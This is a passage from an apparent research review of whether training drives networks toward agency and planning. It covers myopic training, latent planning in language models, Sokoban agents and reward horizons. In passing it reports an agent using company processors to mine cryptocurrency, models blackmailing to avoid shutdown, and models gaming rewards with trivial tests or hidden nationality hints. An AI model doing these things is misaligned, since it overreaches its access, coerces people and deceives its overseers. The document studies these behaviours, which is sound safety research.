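Kapelko defines an ideal agentic function that combines curiosity, which concerns errors in the agent's predictions, with empowerment, which is how much control it has over its future. Another function counts as agentic if it stays within a distance ε of the ideal at each of *n* inputs. If all values lie between 0 and *M*, the agentic share is about

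(2ε / *M*)ⁿ

With ε at 5 percent of *M* and 100 inputs, the share is 0.1¹⁰⁰, or one in 10¹⁰⁰. But the formula gives the same tiny share for any function chosen as the ideal, including one that adds numbers or recognizes cats, and networks learn those routinely. The small share is therefore no evidence that training will fail to produce agency. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes a similar point about animals. Among all possible sets of DNA for a creature as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

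Kapelko's prediction that agency will emerge doesn't follow either. It rests partly on the claim that the agency function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training can reach its lowest point. Kapelko argues that the function is smooth and then treats its convexity as established. Even a function that is convex in a network's outputs is generally not convex in its weights, which are what training changes.

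Kapelko also relies on theorems about how large a network must be to approximate a smooth function. The required size grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks, so a large network could in principle come extremely close to the ideal. Kapelko calculates an error of 10⁻³⁶⁰ for a network with 20 layers and ten billion weights. But these theorems concern the best weights such a network could have, not whether training will find them or how long it will take.

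The most serious gap is that developers train systems to minimize prediction error or maximize reward, not to maximize a combination of curiosity and empowerment. Kapelko's results on the speed of training apply to whatever function training minimizes, so they show that training would quickly reach agency if agency were the objective, but not whether it would do so under any other objective.

If Kapelko's conclusion were still true, training would strongly drive large networks toward agency, whatever their task. Large image classifiers are evidence against this, because they still show almost no agency.

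### Imitating people who have goals

A language model can also produce goal-directed text because people write it. Someone who writes a letter of complaint, plans a trip or describes a chess game has a goal, and a model that predicts the text well has to continue it in a way that fits that goal.

Training a model to predict text doesn't create a general pressure toward agency. Suppose that in some kind of conversation, 30 percent of people steer toward an aim and the rest just chat. A model that predicts steering with a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.611. Raising the probability to 0.4 increases the loss to 0.632, and lowering it to 0.2 increases the loss to 0.639. Training therefore moves the model toward the rate in the text, whether it starts above or below it. Agency rises at first because an untrained network starts with none, and then it levels off, somewhat as complexity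 did under selection in Polyworld. It would rise again if developers added text by more goal-directed writers, including other AI systems.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training a network to imitate people could lead it to plan. People often compare options and choose the best, so a network that predicts what people do may need some internal machinery for reasoning about choices. It might then reuse that machinery to make choices of its own, even on tasks where there is no person to imitate.

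LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI designs, combines imitation and selection in one argument. Its *Goals Without Authors* (2026) distinguishes implicit agency, which is goal-directed behavior that nobody designed into a system, from explicit agency, which comes from scaffolding that prompts a model to keep acting until a task is done. LawZero argues that text prediction gives a model the beginnings of implicit agency, because the model learns from people with goals, including bad ones. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this agency. LawZero cites work by Margaret Li and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning makes a model worse at predicting the full range of human text as it becomes more like a coherent agent.

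In LawZero's most striking example, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that one of their agents had opened a connection from the company's network to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In an experiment staged by Anthropic, models from several developers had control of a fictional company's email and resorted to blackmail when they faced shutdown. Anthropic's Claude stopped blackmailing when researchers told it to put ethical principles first.

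These cases show that models sometimes do harmful things to reach a goal without being told to, but they don't show that this behavior came from imitation. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and scaffolding let them act. LawZero itself notes that such studies tend to find signs of implicit agency without establishing where it comes from.

For example, it is hard to tell why a model resists shutdown. LawZero connects this resistance with the fact that people generally don't want to die, which suggests that the model is imitating people. But a model might also resist because it can't finish its task once it is off. If imitation is the cause, resistance should be strongest in scenes that resemble stories about endangered people or machines, even when the model has no task left to finish. If the task is the cause, resistance should disappear once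 someone else can finish the work.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) describes a similar sequence in more detail. Text prediction enables a model to write as any author. Training to follow instructions then fixes it in one role, such as a helpful assistant. Long reinforcement learning on agentic tasks distorts that role. At first, the model might gather resources because it reasons that they will help with its assignment. This reasoning uses computation, so training gradually removes it, and the model goes on gathering resources for their own sake.

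On this account, selection for efficiency can leave a model with a goal that persists after it has stopped being useful. Kokotajlo expects the largest changes early in agentic training and slower ones later. If goals of this kind usually faded as reinforcement learning continued, that would count against both this account and LawZero's. Reasoning about such strategies did eventually fade in the OLMo checkpoints, but that result comes from a single run and a rough measure.

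Belrose and Pope also regard reinforcement learning as a generalized form of imitation, in which a model copies its own successful runs and avoids copying its failures. On their view, researchers can predict an AI system's goals from the behavior in its training data. This description is mathematically reasonable, but it does not separate the two causes. When a model learns from its own attempts, reward determines which ones it copies, so its agency can far exceed anything in human writing.

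LawZero's proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would be built around a model trained to estimate whether statements are true. LawZero sees no reason for this model to become goal-seeking, since it isn't rewarded for reproducing human writing. The design would remove imitation as a source of agency. It would also remove selection, as long as the model is never rewarded for the effects of its estimates. It wouldn't remove an inductive bias toward search, if networks have one. Researchers could test for such a bias by training a model to predict sequences that don't come from goal-directed behavior, such as weather records, and checking whether it learns to plan.

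## Experiments on text prediction: does it produce planning?

Planning should be hard to learn from text prediction. Each prediction is scored only on the next token, and during training the model always continues from the original text, whatever it predicted, so it can't improve its later scores by steering the text. If it learns to look ahead anyway, either something other than reward is pushing it to, which would be evidence for a drive toward agency, or training rewards looking ahead in a less obvious way.

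### How a one-token score can reward preparation

The reward does reach further, because nearly all language models are transformers, which run the same calculation at every position in a text and let each position use the results from earlier ones. Suppose a story contains the lines "Anna put the keys in the drawer. When she needed them, she opened the drawer." If the model records at the first "drawer" that the keys are now there, it can use that result to predict the final word, even though the result doesn't help predict the period that comes next. The gradient of the loss on the final word therefore runs back into the earlier calculation, and the update strengthens that calculation.

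Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, divide the training signal at position *i* into two parts:

∇ᵢ ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ (summed over all later positions *j*)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the token that follows position *i*, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient through the calculation at that position. The first part improves the next prediction, and the second improves later ones. A passage with 64 predictions has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, though many of the 2,016 may be tiny.

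### Preparation or by-product

Earlier research found that a network's activity at one position often contains information about tokens further on. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. The "pre-caching" hypothesis is that the network computes things that are useless for the next token because they will help with later ones. The "breadcrumbs" hypothesis is that it computes only what helps with the next token, and some of the results happen to be useful at later positions.

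To separate the two, they devised myopic training. The network can still read its earlier results, but the researchers block the gradient from flowing back into them, which removes the second part of the signal. Formally, a network's weights θ̃ are myopic if θ̃ is the choice of θ that minimizes

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

where the last slot holds the weights used at the present position and the other slots hold those used at earlier ones. In other words, with the past held fixed, no other weights would predict the next token better. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic network minus the loss of the best ordinary one. A large gap means that good predictions require preparation.

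Wu and colleagues first built a task with a large gap. At each position, a small two-layer network received a random number *x* and the result of a weighted coin toss. On tails, it had to return *x*. On heads, it had to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is for each position to compute its own sine in the first layer, which never helps with that position's own answer but lets later positions simply add ten finished results.

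Ordinary networks learned this method. Their loss, scaled by how often heads came up, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic networks scored between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would score 1.26. The ordinary networks prepared even when heads came up only 1 percent of the time and about 90 percent of the sines (0.99¹⁰) were never needed. Training will therefore reward preparation that is rarely used, as long as it improves predictions when it is used.

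The results for ordinary text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The ordinary network reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a network that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33. Reading earlier positions thus lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary network and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so by-products alone provided about 94 percent of the benefit of context.

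A network cannot get the other 6 percent without preparation. An ordinary network might prepare more than that, in places where by-products would have worked just as well. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another network that read its earlier results from the finished ordinary network and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so the ordinary network was giving up very little accuracy on the present token to help predict later ones.

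Preparation mattered more in larger models. Wu and colleagues took eight models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and trained an ordinary and a myopic version of each on the same 10 million short passages. From 70 million weights upward, the gap between the two versions grew with size. But all eight models had already had ordinary training before the experiment. The myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation they had learned, which would make the measured gap too small, or they may have needed more time to adjust to losing it, which would make the gap too large.

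### What the myopia gap measures

A later study, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The myopic networks had an average loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53. This gap of 0.76 means that the ordinary networks typically gave the correct token about 2.1 times as much probability as the myopic ones did, compared with 1.13 times for GPT-2's gap of 0.12. The need for preparation must therefore depend on the text and the network's design as well as on size. It also depends on what the network has to learn, because the myopic networks represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones.

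However, a myopia gap can arise without planning. In one of Rofin and colleagues' artificial tasks, a network reads a series of random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". It can do so if each position records whether the token before it was "A" and later positions collect the records. These records don't help predict the next random token, so the myopic networks never learned the task. But they hold information only about the past, like the note of where Anna's keys are. The gap therefore includes the effect of such records as well as any real planning.

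Myopic training can still produce look-ahead in one way. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a calculation that helps with the next token in some places will also run in places where it can only help later. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They found that a network that predicts legal moves in Othello also represented squares with no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than the others. The training signal for those squares came from circuit sharing and from preparation, with no detectable contribution from the next move.

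If planning survived myopic training, weight sharing between positions could explain it, so the result would be weaker evidence for a drive toward agency than it first appears. To rule that out, researchers can also give early and late positions separate weights, as Rofin and colleagues did in their artificial tasks.

In a full-sized language model, by-products again seem to matter more. Rofin and colleagues examined features of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. A feature is a pattern of activity that typically stands for one concept. The features that helped most in predicting up to five tokens ahead tended to affect mainly the next token.

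Preparing for later tokens seems to compete with predicting the next one for the network's resources. Monea and colleagues built a transformer that handles each token in two steps, one to store information for later and one to predict. Its loss was lower than an ordinary transformer's by 0.042 at 53 million weights and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. A control network had the extra step but did not divide the work between the two steps, and its loss was about 0.02 higher than the divided network's at all five sizes. The growth in the advantage therefore came from the extra step, while the conflict between preparation and prediction was small and, by this measure, constant.

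### Planning one word ahead

Other researchers have looked for plans to write a specific later word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. A network must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must cause it to produce a context in which the word fits. Being able to read the later word from the network's activity is not enough. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas is" may represent "Austin" as early as "Texas", and that representation may later cause it to write "Austin". This does not meet the second condition, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

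The main test used the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family 458 such descriptions, about 23 percent of which called for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion did better, and the one with 14 billion chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

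The smaller models could sometimes work out the right word but didn't use it when choosing the word before it. Given the right article, the model with 8 billion weights produced the intended noun more than 80 percent of the time. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models calculated the right number of animals but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To test whether a planned word affects the choice of article before it, Hanna and Ameisen identified features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the article. When they switched these features off in cases the models had got right, the models became less likely to write "an". When they made the features five times as strong in cases the models had got wrong, the models became much more likely to write "an", including the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Strengthening random features didn't help.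 The noun features also worked partly through other features that favor "an", which suggests a short causal chain from the planned word to the article.

This is good evidence of planning, but training rewards the planning. After a model reads "is", the next token is the article, and the correct article depends on the noun. Representing "accountant" at that point lowers the loss on the next token, so even myopic training would favor it. The noun is one token beyond what myopic training rewards, but representing it helps the model predict the article because the human author chose the article to suit the noun.

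The reward also helps explain the errors. Because "a" is far more common than "an", a model that always writes "a" is usually right, and planning helps only in the remaining cases. Changing the planning features had almost no effect when the correct word was "a". In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few planning features, and no model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3's limited ability in Spanish may be the reason.

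### Rhymes and longer plans

Writing a rhyming couplet involves planning further ahead, because a poet often builds the second line around its last word. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Normally the second line ended with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit" instead, which shows that the planned word had shaped the words before it as well as the rhyme.

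Gemma-2-2B solved the same problem differently. When Nainani and colleagues gave it the same line, it answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The model selected a rhyming word when it reached the end of the line, without planning it in advance.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. The model with 14 billion weights rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or 80 percent counting matching vowels as rhymes. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line.

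The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, so these features influenced a word several tokens away. But the rest of the line hardly adapted to the new rhyme, and the models were about as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the altered wording. The features therefore met the first condition of Hanna and Ameisen's definition but mostly not the second. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, and strengthening these could produce a whole phrase such as "in the night".

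Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, on rhyming couplets. They trained probes to predict the second line's rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. The probes did this well in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line took on the new rhyme 67 percent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, and between 0 and 7 percent of the time in the other 13 models.

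Most of those 13 models kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at that word instead, the largest Qwen and Llama models switched rhymes about three-quarters of the time. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (2026) found the same reliance in most open models with up to 30 billion weights. So the information at the line break was available to the probes, but most of the models didn't use it.

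Size alone doesn't explain which models plan this way. Llama's 70-billion-weight model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, but the line break had almost no influence on its rhymes. Within the Gemma-3 family, the rate was 0 percent at 12 billion weights and 67 percent at 27 billion. These rates come from only five pairs of couplets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be chance. Ma and Rui measured only whether the rhyme changed, so even Gemma-3-27B might fail Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

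Planning also varies within a single model. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. Of the 24 they could classify, the model had planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one case, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which is item 1 in Python because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma, eight tokens before it wrote the 1. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

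These tasks also help show whether text prediction alone can produce planning. Haiku and the main Qwen-3 models had received further training, which could have produced their planning. But Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B and found that it often planned too, though less well. It solved all 11 tasks on which the chat version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the chat version had planned.

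In one failure, the base model had two competing plans for a mathematical formula. One was for the "2" in the correct version, and the other was for a minus sign that led to a wrong version. When the researchers suppressed the second plan, the model wrote the correct formula. Further training seems to have improved how the model chooses between plans rather than created its ability to plan. But the comparison covers only one base model and its further-trained version, and it favors the further-trained version because the researchers selected only tasks which that model had solved.

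### Can further training remove the ability?

These studies compared finished models, so they can't show whether planning ever fades while the loss continues to improve. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that another ability, in-context learning, can appear during training and then disappear even as the loss continues to improve. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

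Singh and colleagues showed their networks eight labeled images of handwritten characters and had them label a ninth. During training, a network could find a matching character among the eight and copy its label, or it could memorize the labels of 32,000 images. Both methods gave the right answer. To see which one a network was using, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels, so that only copying would work.

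Copying developed first. An earlier study had stopped at 500,000 training steps, when the ability was still growing and looked permanent. Singh and colleagues continued for up to 50 million steps, and copying gradually gave way to memorization while the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks didn't prevent the shift. Using more kinds of characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it.

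The result fits poorly with the argument from compression, according to which a network should prefer one general method to thousands of stored responses. The networks learned the general method first, and it already solved the task, but they then stopped using it. Their inductive bias favored stored responses, though the penalty on weights could reverse it.

Latent planning might fade in a similar way. A model that has seen enough descriptions of accountants could memorize that "an" follows them and no longer need to represent the noun in advance. This is only a possibility, because Singh and colleagues used small networks and artificial data, and studied label copying rather than planning. Researchers could check this by repeating the "a" or "an" test on successive checkpoints of one language model. If the planning features weakened while the model's choice of article stayed accurate, stored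 responses would probably have replaced the plan.

### Does planning grow because it pays?

The evidence that most favors a drive toward agency is that planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 family, where the basic training objective was the same. Greater knowledge doesn't fully explain the increase, since some smaller models had learned the right word but failed to use it in time. Larger models made more use of what they had learned, which is roughly what we would expect from a drive after controlling for capability.

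But the planning appeared mainly where it lowered the loss. Models constantly have to choose between "a" and "an", and a wrong choice raises the loss considerably. Couplets are rare, and knowing the rhyme helps only a little in predicting the words in the middle of a line. Hanna and Ameisen think that models therefore learn to plan one kind of case at a time, starting with those where planning reduces the loss most, and that larger models have room for more of them. If they are right, planning can increase with model size without any general push toward it.

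The planning is short-range and patchy, which fits this explanation better than a general drive toward planning. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. A general drive should have produced longer plans in more kinds of text, and a 70-billion-weight model should not still have relied on looking back at earlier text for its rhymes. Text prediction can produce planning, but the evidence so far favors the view that it does so only where planning improves prediction.

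Planning a word is also much less than pursuing a goal, which requires adjusting to obstacles. Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing for such adjustment when they gave models the wrong article, as in "is a" before "accountant". The most persistent models still wrote the intended noun next in 30 to 40 percent of cases, even though the result was ungrammatical. A system pursuing the word could have written "a certified accountant" instead, but the test counted only the next word and would have missed this.

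Text prediction puts little pressure on a model to learn such detours. If it predicts the wrong article, training supplies the right one, and the mistake has no further consequences. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in reinforcement learning.

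## Experiments on reinforcement learning: does planning outgrow the reward?

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, so researchers have used the game to test whether reinforcement learning will teach a network to plan when nobody has built planning into it.

### Planning that nobody built in

In Sokoban, a player on a small grid pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push, such as into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 computer-generated levels. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step, and each attempt ended after at most 120 steps.

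Their best network was recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network runs its calculation three times before every move, and nothing in its design lists possible moves or predicts their results. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. Three rival designs with built-in planning solved between 56 and 84 percent.

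The agent also did better with extra time. When Guez and colleagues blocked its moves for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 percent more of the levels in a harder set. An agent that only looked up stored responses would gain little from seeing the same board again. Still, this evidence is behavioral, and an agent that had learned many rules of thumb might behave the same way.

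In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the internal workings of an agent of the same design. They define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. They trained one probe to predict, from the agent's memory at a single square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction, and another to predict the agent's own path. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the agent had already worked out much of what it would later do.

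Together, the predictions for all the squares trace routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first laid out the obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, its routes more accurately predicted what it later did.

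To check that the agent used the routes, they built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long path for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short path. They then altered its memory to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as used. The agent now took the long path in 90 to 99 percent of the first set and 56 to 81 percent of the second, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size made it do so in at most about a third of cases. This is much stronger evidence of planning than researchers found in GPT-OSS-20B, whose moves did not change when they altered any single layer.

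In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels that an agent can't solve greedily. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90 percent accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the box went the new way about half the time. In many of the failures, the new push would have trapped the box, and the agent seems to have avoided it.

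### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the planning to particular weights. The agent's memory consists of 96 channels, each a map of the board. The researchers could read the plan directly in 59 of them. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

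The network first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Certain weights then extend each mark to the neighboring square, because a box that moves right ends up one square further right. These weights therefore contain part of a model of how moves change the board. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the blocked route, erasing its last few steps so that another can form in its place. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

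When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the 59 channels had stored, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they erased the other 37. They found the same kind of route-extending weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the planning was not unique to one run.

The account is incomplete because 21 channels had no clear meaning. The 2024 study also looked for signs that the network assigns values to several complete plans and picks the best, but found none. The agent plans, but it may not search in the sense Hubinger and colleagues meant.

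### What happens as training continues

If training drives systems toward agency, planning should keep growing after the agent has mastered the task. Bush and colleagues examined 50 checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps and found that readable plans and the benefit of extra thinking time appeared together. Taufeeque and colleagues, who followed training for much longer, found that the benefit of eight extra thinking steps emerged within 70 million training steps and grew a little more until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

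That is closer to what the "permit" reading predicts, but a smaller benefit doesn't necessarily mean less planning. The agent had also learned to give itself time to plan. It sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though each step in this version carries a 0.1-point penalty. Most of the loops begin in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is still poor, and the plan improves faster during loops than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about 75 percent of the early loops. Networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty replaced many of their loops with standing still.

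The rewards explain why an agent would wait only on some levels. Six extra steps reduce the reward by 0.6 points. They also raise the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, which adds about 0.47 points from the 10-point prize, plus a little for extra boxes. Waiting on every level would therefore leave the total reward roughly unchanged, while waiting only on levels that need it would increase it. If the agent got better at choosing those levels, forced waiting would help it less even if it planned as much as before.

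Alternatively, the agent may have replaced some of its planning with stored responses, much as Singh and colleagues' networks stopped copying labels and memorized them. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues found that built-in planning helps agents most while they are learning. Shallow look-ahead did as well as more complex methods, except on the hardest reasoning tasks. These results fit the idea that planning discovers good moves and the network then stores many of them. To choose between the two explanations in Sokoban, researchers would have to measure how much the agent's moves depend on its plan at successive checkpoints, for example by erasing the plan and counting the levels the agent still solves.

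### Tasks that stored responses can solve

A network trained on only a few levels could memorize a solution to each. Guez and colleagues tested for this by training a large and a small version of their network on sets of 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000 training levels, the small network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, but the large network's was only 6.5 points lower. The large network had learned a mostly general method, although it was rewarded only for solving those 10,000 levels.

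This supports the argument from compression, whereas the label-copying experiment, in which stored responses prevailed, counted against it. The design of the Sokoban experiment probably affected the result. The network applies the same weights at every square, so a rule it learns in one part of the board works everywhere, and it is poorly suited to storing separate solutions. Ten thousand levels is also a lot to store. A cleaner test would repeat a single long level until the agent solved it perfectly.

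The general method also works beyond the puzzles used in training, up to a point. The original agent's performance fell by only 3.5 percent when it faced seven boxes instead of four. In the 2024 study, researchers replaced the network's output stage so that it could handle larger boards. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on every board up to 15 squares wide and failed from 16 onward, however long it had to think. In the 2025 study, researchers had to manually strengthen the route-extending weights by 40 percent for the network to solve a level 40 squares wide.

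So a planning method can overshoot the distances that training rewarded, but the overshoot here is limited, and nothing suggests that it grows by itself. The main Sokoban result doesn't test for a drive to plan beyond what the reward favors, since solving the puzzle requires planning. The agent planned about 50 steps ahead in attempts that could last 120, so its plans were useful for earning reward. Testing for such a drive requires varying how much foresight the reward favors.

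### Changing how far the reward reaches

Researchers usually set a reward horizon with the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps later counts for γᵏ of its value. Suppose that one path at a fork gives 1 point immediately and the other gives 2 points one step later. The second path is worth 2γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.5. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the best choice switches at this value, although the environment and the rewards stay the same. At another fork, going left is best when γ is very small or very large, and going right is best in between, so steadily lengthening the horizon can reverse an agent's behavior more than once.

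These calculations show only what the reward favors, not whether trained networks look further ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) defines the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. At that setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent. In the study, networks learned to adjust another program's settings while it ran. They did well on small problems but failed badly on large ones, where runs lasted longer than the effective horizon. If training tended to push planning past the reward horizon, the networks might have done better on the large problems. But those problems could also be harder for other reasons, and the paper offers the short horizon only as a conjectured explanation.

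*MONA* comes closest to isolating the effect of the optimization horizon, because its experiments keep the supervision identical and change only how far back each reward counts. In one experiment, an agent on a grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box dropping in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can score twice. An agent that optimized only its next step, aided by a rating for moves that looked useful, did what the designers intended. As the optimization horizon grew, the agent switched to blocking the camera.

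The researchers calculated the best behavior for each horizon exactly, so an agent with a short horizon could not have developed extra foresight. Their experiment with a language model is more informative. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program to solve it. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for the number of tests the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike the one-step method, also credited the second reward to the test-writing.

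With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer, which even a bad program could pass. The model given one-step training didn't learn to do this, and its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. Each method had ten runs. Both versions wrote trivial tests during training, and the reward for tests didn't penalize them, but only ordinary training reinforced the behavior.

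This is the best evidence in this area that training strengthens foresight only when the reward favors it. The model sometimes set up a later success, but training reinforced the habit only when that success earned reward. The evidence is limited because each episode had only two steps and the experiment tracked one undesirable strategy rather than planning in general. The prompt also described the model as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it tried.

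Another *MONA* experiment gives similar evidence. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, but one-step training did not. The hints returned when a fixed copy of the model made the decision used to score the rewrite. That score depended on the later result, so training again rewarded the rewrite for its effect on the decision.

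### Foresight without a reward for it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes an apparent exception. An agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more on the current turn but loses a full point on the next. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points per turn, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set γ to 0, so only the current turn counted. As expected, a simple learner almost always defected.

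They then trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest with copies of the strongest. The rewards and discount factor stayed the same, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher, so they were copied more often. Each learner's updates still took no account of future rewards, but selection between learners favored behavior with better long-term results. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best long-term results is selecting in the same way.

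Some foresight appeared even without this selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a common method that estimates an action's value from the rewards that have accompanied it, settled on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Since the learner rarely changed its move, it usually cooperated after cooperating, for 0 points, and defected after defecting, for −0.5. It therefore estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection, although defecting earns more points on any given turn.

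The learner did not plan, because it never considered the next turn. But someone who observed only its behavior would see an agent that gives up an immediate gain for a later one that its reward did not cover. Tests for a drive toward planning therefore need evidence from inside the network, or situations in which the learned habit and real foresight lead to different choices.

### Sparse and dense rewards

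Rewards also differ in how often they come. An agent with a dense reward, which gives a point for every step toward a goal, can succeed by following the points. An agent with a sparse reward, which gives a point only at the end, may have to look further ahead. Xu and Rivera (2024) use this difference in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, where they score a policy as more goal-directed if it resembles the best policy for a sparse reward more than it resembles the best policy for a dense reward or random choices.

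In random environments with 10 states and 4 actions, simple classifiers could distinguish policies that solved for a reward from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, since reward-seeking policies tend to move on and keep more states within reach. Xu and Rivera then trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on worked math problems. The loss covered every token of the answer for some copies and only 1 or 10 tokens for others. Using the models' activations, a classifier correctly ranked the copies by how sparse their loss was, even on a different set of math problems.

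The result shows that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace in a network, but not that it makes the network more goal-directed, because the measure is based on that assumption. The language models also learned only to reproduce given answers, so neither kind of loss depended on the consequences of their actions. A real test would be to train two agents on the same long task, giving one its reward in small portions and the other the same total at the end, and compare how they handle new obstacles.

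### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

The evidence that reinforcement learning improves language models' performance on long tasks is strong when the training tasks are also long. *T1* (2026) describes a model trained to complete tasks using a computer's command line. On a standard set of these tasks, learning from demonstrations raised the model's score by 5.6 percentage points, and reinforcement learning added another 14.6. On a set of longer tasks, the model matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

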